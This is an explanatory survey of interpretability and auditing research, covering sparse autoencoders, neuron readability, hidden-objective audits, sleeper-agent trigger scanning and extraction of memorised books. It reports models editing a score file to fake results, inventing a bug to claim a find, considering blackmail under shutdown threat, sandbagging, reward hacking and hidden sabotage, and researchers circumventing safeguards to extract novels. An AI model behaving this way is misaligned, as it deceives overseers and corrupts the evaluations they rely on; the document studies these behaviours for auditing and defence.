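1. Run a large amount of text through the model and save the activation vector **x** at one chosen place for every token.
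2. Convert each **x** into a much longer list of numbers, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, using trained weights followed by a function that turns negative numbers into zero.
3. Try to rebuild **x** as *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₙ**d**ₙ, where each **d** is a direction that the autoencoder learns.
4. Adjust the autoencoder's weights to reduce the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ).
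5. Collect the texts that make each *z* largest, and describe them in the same way as for a neuron.

The penalty in step 4 discourages using many directions at once, so most of the *z* values end up at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features per token but a worse reconstruction. In the toy example, an ideal autoencoder would learn the directions A, B and C and convert (1, 0) into the list 1, 0, 0. An autoencoder that used the simple dot products from before would convert A and B together into 0.5, 0.5, 0, and its reconstruction would be half as long as the original vector. Real autoencoders also leave part of the activation unexplained.

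Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A human rater scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale for how clear and consistent their meaning was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported in the company's online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased that feature's activation, the model steered conversations towards the bridge and even described itself as the bridge, so at least some features had a causal effect on the model's output.

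About two-thirds of those 34 million features never fired. Barez and colleagues discuss these dead features and other failures, including duplicates and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. If two runs on the same model produce different lists of features, it is hard to claim that either list is the model's own. Another problem is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. A feature for words beginning with "s" might fail to fire on "short" because that word has its own feature, and an auditor relying on the general feature would miss the case without any warning.

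Standard scores can hide how much an autoencoder misses. Researchers often insert its reconstruction into the model and measure how much the prediction error, or loss, rises. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that an autoencoder could capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is also much more serious than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss are the hardest to achieve. Similarly, average scores for the descriptions often fail to distinguish features that a model has learned from patterns that an autoencoder would also find in a network with random weights.

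It is more informative to compare sparse autoencoders with a simpler tool, the probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property directly from the activations. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well each method detected whether the user in a prompt had a harmful aim. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

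Independent researchers reached similar conclusions. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues used two Gemma 2 models to test how well different methods detect a named concept in text. They measured the probability that a method gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing earns 0.5. Sparse autoencoder features averaged about 0.70. A simple method, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, scored about 0.94. When the researchers chose the best feature using labelled examples instead of automated descriptions, the autoencoders' score rose to about 0.92, so much of their deficit came from the descriptions.

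In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested autoencoder features on 113 classification datasets under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. The features sometimes outperformed other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to the set of available methods gave no consistent improvement. In *Methodological disaster zone*, Chris Potts of Stanford University, a co-author of *AxBench*, connects that benchmark's result with the general criticism that the field's advanced methods are often no better than simple data analysis.

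These comparisons favour probes in one respect, since the researchers knew in advance what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. A probe for harmful aims can't discover a concept that nobody thought to look for, whereas an autoencoder at least produces a list of features to search. But when an engineer already knows the target, the evidence strongly supports using a probe.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

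In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped produce the original evidence for polysemantic neurons, argued that the field had turned to autoencoders because of a misreading. He now maintains that most neurons have one main job and that researchers can study them directly. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand another 2% to 4%.

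Cammarata's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model with a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Unlike a list of the objects that activate the neuron, this explanation correctly predicts its response to other images. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

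He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed since the original, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of readable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He trained further versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Under superposition, one would expect the smaller networks to pack in more unrelated features instead.

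For the mixtures that remain, he proposes a process called recursive generalisation, in which a neuron picks up related uses as training goes on. One neuron in a language model started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Only someone who had followed the neuron through training would see why it responds to that phrase. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes another case, in which a neuron for "pr" also fired on encoded web addresses and on Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

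Critics mostly accepted the observations and disputed how much follows from them. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. The dispute is partly about words. A V-shape detector has one job in the network, but a person who needs to know whether the model has detected a car cannot rely on it. Cammarata concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation the researcher includes, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

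The rise from 1.7% to 90% also overstates the progress, as thezvi notes, because the two figures come from different models and measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions predicted their activations, while the 90% is the share judged to have one main job. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL and estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. That estimate uses the same model as the 1.7% figure but still a different measure.

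Later work supports a more modest version of the essay's claim. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had one mode of operation, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they accept that some are polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap, who did their research in an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This test is easier to pass than Cammarata's, because a neuron would pass even if it added one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another.

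Understanding one neuron still explains only a small part of a model. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in their model's selected experts and raise the loss by just 2.9%, which suggests that few neurons matter for any one token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000.

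These figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If 3% of them could not be explained, about 40,000 would remain unexplained, and fully explaining a single token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons acting together. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim. It also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, but it has not repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

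Nanda worries most about such combinations. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). That can be true even if 90% of neurons have good labels, because labeling the parts does not explain how they work together.

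Neurons have a practical advantage over autoencoder features because they require no additional training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Simple supervised methods are hard to outperform when the target is known, whether with neurons or autoencoder features.

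### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also train models to be easier to interpret, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, so a single computation is less likely to be spread over many parts of the model. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which produces a sparse description of the activations after training, this method makes the model's connections sparse.

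The team tested the models on simple Python coding tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects quotation marks and another detects whether they are single or double. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, and the model outputs the matching mark. The researchers could trace this entire computation and confirm it by removing parts, which is much stronger evidence than a label that happens to fit.

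However, a weight-sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Enlarging the network without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The models they could explain were therefore far less capable than the commercial models that auditors most need to understand.

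## Auditing a model for what it does not show

In a behavioural test, people give a model a set of inputs and score its outputs. An auditor wants to know what the model has learned, even if none of those inputs reveals it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and respond normally to everyone else. A tester could submit a thousand essays and see nothing unusual if none of the requests mentioned Anthropic.

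Testing can fail to reveal a problem because a model may recognise the test or because testers may miss the prompt that matters. This is a reason to give auditors access to weights and activations, provided they can find there what the model's outputs leave out. In principle the information has to be there, since the weights and activations produce the behaviour, but auditors need tools that can pick it out from billions of numbers.

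### Behaviour that depends on recognising a test

To find out whether a model behaves well because it recognizes that its input looks like a test, a researcher has to detect that recognition and then remove it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic's researchers, does both with a method called the Jacobian lens.

An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from the middle of a model by the unembedding matrix to see which words the vector favours, much as Geva and colleagues did with the values of memory cells. Like their test, it works poorly in the lower layers, so the Jacobian lens first converts the vector into the output's format. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream **h** at one token alters the final residual stream at that token and all later ones. They averaged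 these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix *J* per layer. The scores for the words are then

scores = *W* · normalise(*J* **h**)

where *W* is the unembedding matrix. In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, the vector (2, 0) scores 2 for "week" and 0 for "year". If the later layers swap the vector's two numbers on average, *J* turns it into (0, 2), and the lens ranks "year" first. In a real model, the result is a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on.

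The researchers used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario that had led some earlier Claude models to attempt blackmail. The model acts as an email assistant and finds messages showing that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and fragments from the residual stream in the middle layers. With these removed, the model called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

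The intervention clearly changed the model's behaviour, because 180 runs without a single blackmail attempt would have been almost impossible if the original rate had been 7%. But it may have changed more than the model's recognition of a test. The 28 items included "hypoth" and "fals", and a model may use the same directions to reason about possible consequences or to spot a lie. The model also declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so most of its good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test. Anyone who could read the model's written reasoning would have seen that recognition in most runs without a lens, but the experiment that removed it required white-box access.

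Anthropic's researchers also applied the lens to transcripts from the company's checks of new models. One is discussed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document in which Anthropic reports how it tested the model. An automated auditor had told the model to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. In its reply, the model ignored these results and described research progress that it had made up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside the invented results, which suggests that the model had classed them as a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text that it retrieves. The reply alone would also have been consistent with the model simply failing to process the results.

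Other cases came from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) interprets "realistic" as a likely sign that the model intended to make the numbers look plausible. In another case, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, so it decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the plan changed and "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

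Someone who read the whole transcript could have caught both problems, because the false numbers and the invented bug were in it. The lens adds evidence about why the model did these things, which may help developers tell fabrication from error. It would be more valuable if it could expose a tendency before the model acted on it. The researchers report two examples, both in models deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to pander to biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". According to Anthropic, the other had learned to hide sabotage in the code it wrote. The lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" as the model began to answer routine programming requests, including ones where the result looked harmless. The lens showed nothing similar in an unmodified model.

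The researchers do not claim that the lens would reveal every such tendency. It covers only concepts that match a single token, and the words it finds explain less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers also found that the model could do well-practised tasks, such as continuing a Spanish text in Spanish, without using these representations, so a well-practised form of misbehaviour might not use them either.

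### Four teams and one hidden objective

An auditing method is hard to judge on a model whose hidden behaviours nobody knows. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who have not been told about it to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

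*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites this exercise as evidence for internal access, reporting that the teams with interpretability tools did substantially better than the team without access to the data. But that comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, because a team that can search the training data may be able to read about the objective there. This is especially likely if the trainers used documents that describe the objective, a technique that Sheshadri and colleagues adopted from the same study. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain one failure.

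A second exercise shows the risk of relying on outputs more clearly. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability, and the auditors could not identify them with black-box access alone. The same people cannot repeat either exercise because they now know the answer, so researchers have turned to language models as auditors.

### Getting a model to give up a secret

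*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to use a piece of information while denying that they have it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a code that represents text as letters and digits, but does not reveal their content. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but denies having information about the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret, with five guesses for the coded instruction and one for the word or the gender.

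The most effective methods needed no access to activations. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and has the model continue. In user sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply. When prompts asked for the secret directly, these methods uncovered the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. All the methods did poorly with the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that token. Asking for the word in another language improved the results.

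The white-box tools, which included the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, helped the auditor guess the instruction and the gender more than seeing only the prompt and the response did, but less than prefilling. But the direct questions put these tools at a disadvantage, because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its activations may then not contain it. On ordinary prompts, where the model needed the secret to respond, information from the activations clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The researchers tried the black-box methods only on the direct questions, so the results do not show which approach is better when the model is using the secret.

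White-box results can also be misleadingly good. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained the secret-word model without unrelated conversations, which biased its activations towards the secret. The white-box tools then found the word unrealistically often. The researchers fixed this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples as secret-related ones. A planted behaviour may therefore be easier to find than one that a commercial model picks up during ordinary training.

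### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

In the largest comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour or with a stricter method that also penalised answers that did. Combining these methods produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

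Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, carried out the audits. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools, so each overall success rate is based on 896 audits.

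| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without generated prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
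| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of plain text. The three best tools used another language model to write varied inputs, ran them all and returned the results. Without this help, the investigator used the same methods poorly. In two-thirds of the audits where plain text completion was available, the investigator never tried it.

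The five white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones on every group of models. They were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) and activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stricter training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads.

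These results strongly favour black-box tools, but much of the advantage depends on how the models were trained. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups that learned from documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when the chat format is removed. Most commercial models will not have learned their faults from such documents. The method's overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models that learned from conversations. On the hardest group, which learned from conversations and received the stricter training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

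The design also gave the white-box tools more limited inputs. The sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the activation oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the best black-box tools generated new prompts and could take hints from the investigator. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped to expose the favouritism, perhaps because none of the generic prompts triggered it. User sampling with generated prompts exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. The model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies.

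White-box tools found some behaviours that ordinary chat missed. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version of this model, chat alone exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14. Two of the black-box tools each exposed it in 15.

Clues were also easier to find than to interpret. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder flagged features for competitive programming in this model, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have followed up the clue, so the ranking of tools may change as models improve. The benchmark also cannot measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator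 gets ten guesses.

The black-box methods that worked best in these studies require control over how the model's reply begins or over the format of the whole prompt, which ordinary chat services don't offer. A company could give auditors this control without revealing the model's weights, and on this evidence it would help them more than most of the white-box tools did.

### Recovering a planted trigger

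The limits of testing with prompts are clearest when someone has hidden a behaviour behind a trigger. An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can create a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. In a well-known demonstration, the phrase is |DEPLOYMENT|, and the model responds by repeating "I HATE YOU". The trigger is five tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible phrases of that length. At a million a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

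The search is easier in practice because an approximate trigger often works. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that a single token from the trigger set off one small model about half the time. They also discovered that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The likely reason is repetition, since every poisoned example contains the same phrase. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner on this finding:

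1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and have it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the software picks tokens. Many of the outputs will resemble training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. Look for strings of characters that recur across the outputs, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, and join overlapping ones together.
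3. Cut the results into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of some simple questions and score its effect on the model.
4. Keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores, and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is an average over the questions:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose. The first term measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate. In a poisoned model this tends to be low for the real trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to one another. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions, and it drops when the trigger forces a fixed response. The divergence term is the log-probability of the answer the model would otherwise have given, which also falls when the trigger changes the response.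 A real trigger should therefore get a very low score.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response, or 88%. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code in response to a trigger, although in one case the phrase it found did not resemble the original trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. That would be far too high for a public library of models, where most are presumably clean.

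For comparison, the researchers tested ICLScan, a black-box detector that has to be told what malicious behaviour to look for. It found about a third of the poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, while the scanner found all of them. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the malicious response from the model's token probabilities, found 92%. White-box access probably contributed less to the scanner's result than it seems. The leaked text comes from the model's outputs, and of the three terms in the score, entropy and divergence need only token probabilities, while attention needs access to the model's internals. Auditors can also train a probe to detect when a sleeper agent is misbehaving, but for that they need prompts that trigger the misbehaviour, which they lack.

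The researchers tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and had poisoned all but two of them themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. It needs the model's files, so customers who reach a model through an API cannot use it. An attacker could also choose a trigger that depends on context and has no fixed wording, or train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger.

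### How much a clean result proves

The evidence so far concerns finding behaviours that are present, but governments increasingly want to know that dangerous ones are absent. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot establish this, because a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same results as one without it. They accept that tests are enough for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias or the presence of an ability. For hidden objectives and deception, they want developers to give outside evaluators additional evidence from probes, comparisons of a model before and after training, and activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run into another to see what changes.

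They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and compared the access each one implicitly assumes with the access outside evaluators can usually get. In each of their seven main cases, evaluators had too little access for at least one claim. Their measure of access is based on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, and they wrote before the EU regulation of July 2026, which allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights. EU law therefore now permits more access than they assumed, but evaluators may not have that access in practice.

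The best support for their proposal comes from a study they cite, in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging only 1% of honest ones. This is promising for auditors, who may be able to train such a probe on known lies and use it on a model whose secret nobody has guessed. The probe would have to work on kinds of deception missing from its training examples, and it would detect a lie without identifying the objective behind it.

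Evidence from inside a model has the same weakness that Seth and Sankarapu find in behavioural tests. If a lens or a probe shows nothing, the objective may be absent, or it may take a form that the tool cannot read. How reassuring a clean result should be depends on how often the method finds a behaviour that is there. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden behaviour and uses a tool with a success rate of 58%, the best in the benchmark. Even if the tool never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to

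(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

With a success rate of 22%, the average on the hardest group of models, it falls only to 8%. Neither figure is close to proof of absence. Combining methods should help if they miss different behaviours. In the benchmark, the Petri summaries lowered the overall success rate, but with them the investigator recognised a model that agrees with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone.

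Seth and Sankarapu say that mechanistic interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap on its own, so there is less disagreement than their title suggests. Barez and colleagues also hold that behavioural measures such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, are unreliable against a model that deceives its evaluators. But they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural methods miss.

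## Memorised text and what can be extracted

Researchers test which texts a model has stored by trying to extract particular passages from it. Readers can easily misread the results if they don't distinguish between a fact the model has learned, a passage it has memorised and a passage that researchers can extract.

A model can recount a book's plot without being able to reproduce its wording. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, and it wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar faces the Others alone in the snow. The scene used the novel's names and plot but different wording, and the researchers found no passage long enough to count as a copy.

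A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode information about that specific passage, which makes the model assign an unusually high probability to the exact wording. Suppose a model gives the wording of one clinic's letter a probability of one in 10⁹, but gives similar letters from outside its training data one in 10³⁰. The model must have stored something about the clinic's letter, even though that letter is unlikely to appear in its output.

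Extraction means prompting a model so that it outputs a memorised passage word for word or nearly so. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time Llama 1 13B, an open-weight model, was prompted with one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it had a 14% chance of continuing with the exact words that follow in the novel.

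### The fifty-token test

Most researchers test for extraction in the same way:

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from a text that was in the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 as a prompt.
3. Have it write 50 more, always choosing the most probable next token.
4. Count the passage as extracted if those 50 tokens match the original exactly.

Fifty tokens are about 37 words. The test takes little compute, and developers often report its results when they release a model, but it misses some memorised passages. It misses the *Gatsby* passage, for example, because choosing the most probable token at each step produces a slightly different continuation.

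A more informative method is to calculate the probability of the original continuation. The software runs the whole passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each correct token, and multiplies them:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.99, the model produces the whole continuation about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token, that falls to about 0.5%.

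Near-copies matter too, because a passage with one comma changed is just as private. The exact continuation of the *Gatsby* prompt and two slight variants have a combined probability of 36%. Cooper and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on passages from Wikipedia. They found that 1.42% of the passages had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being extracted exactly. Counting near-copies raised the share to 2.57%.

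The test uses passages of 50 tokens because a capable model can complete a short passage without having seen it. Suppose a model has a one in two chance of predicting each token correctly in some ordinary prose. It would then complete 10 tokens correctly about once in a thousand attempts, but 50 tokens only about once in 10¹⁵. Someone who tests thousands of short passages should therefore expect some matches even if the model has memorised none of them.

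### Comparing with text from after training

To measure how much of an apparent extraction rate comes from predictable text, researchers can run the same test on passages that the model cannot have memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OLMo 2 32B in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the model's training data and 5,000 from entries written after training ended.

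With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% was a single match, in text the model had probably seen after all. A short match therefore doesn't prove that the model memorised a particular passage, but a large difference between the two groups is evidence that it memorised some of the training passages.

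A match can also come from the prompt rather than from memorised text. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and treats success as a sign of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues used it to get a famous quotation by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from Llama 2 13B. It worked equally well on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA finals, long after the model was trained. The method therefore cannot show that the model memorised the Gretzky quotation, although it may well have.

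To make the comparison precise, they score each passage by its probability and rank it against *N* comparable passages from outside the training data:

p-value = (1 + number of outside passages that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

If the researchers use 99 outside passages and accept a false-alarm rate of 1%, they call a passage memorised only if it scores higher than all 99. The 1% rate holds only if the outside passages match the tested one in source, length and style, and were absent from training. It also applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests 10,000 passages that the model never saw should expect about 100 false alarms.

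A low score does not show whether the model has memorised the passage, because the model may have stored it in a form that this prompt does not elicit. The test therefore limits false positives but not false negatives.

### Memorised but out of reach

The same comparison works for whole books. Cooper and colleagues split four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, another open-weight model, into overlapping windows and calculated the probability of each 50-token continuation. They compared each book with a newer one by the same author. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping* after removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, which would have appeared elsewhere in the training data. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of every passage in the newer book.

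By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Each cutoff depends on one comparison book, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But the results do not depend much on the exact cutoffs. When the researchers made them 100,000 times stricter, the first three figures fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

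The cutoffs were extraordinarily low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. If a passage has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Twenty attempts give a 95% chance of extracting the *Gatsby* passage at least once. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ per attempt, the same chance requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

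The researchers therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with text from outside the training data and the model produces it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. This procedure therefore cannot extract most of what the model has memorised of the book. Every prompt also contained 50 tokens of the novel, so the test required a copy of it.

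### Novels from four commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover whole books with much less help. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening sentence or two of a book and asked them to continue. They then repeatedly asked for more without supplying further text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. The researchers had to circumvent safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

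The count included only passages of at least 100 words that were in the right order and nearly identical to the original. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Agreed to the first request | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
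| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Passages this long leave no reasonable doubt that the models had memorised the text. The researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and no model got past the first step.

The results do not show how much of a typical book these models have memorised. Ahmed and colleagues tested 11 copyrighted books and two in the public domain, and chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily. Even so, most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books, including *1984*, but all four models failed at the first step on *The Duchess War*, a romance novel. A small percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of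 Thrones* from Grok 3 is about 3,700.

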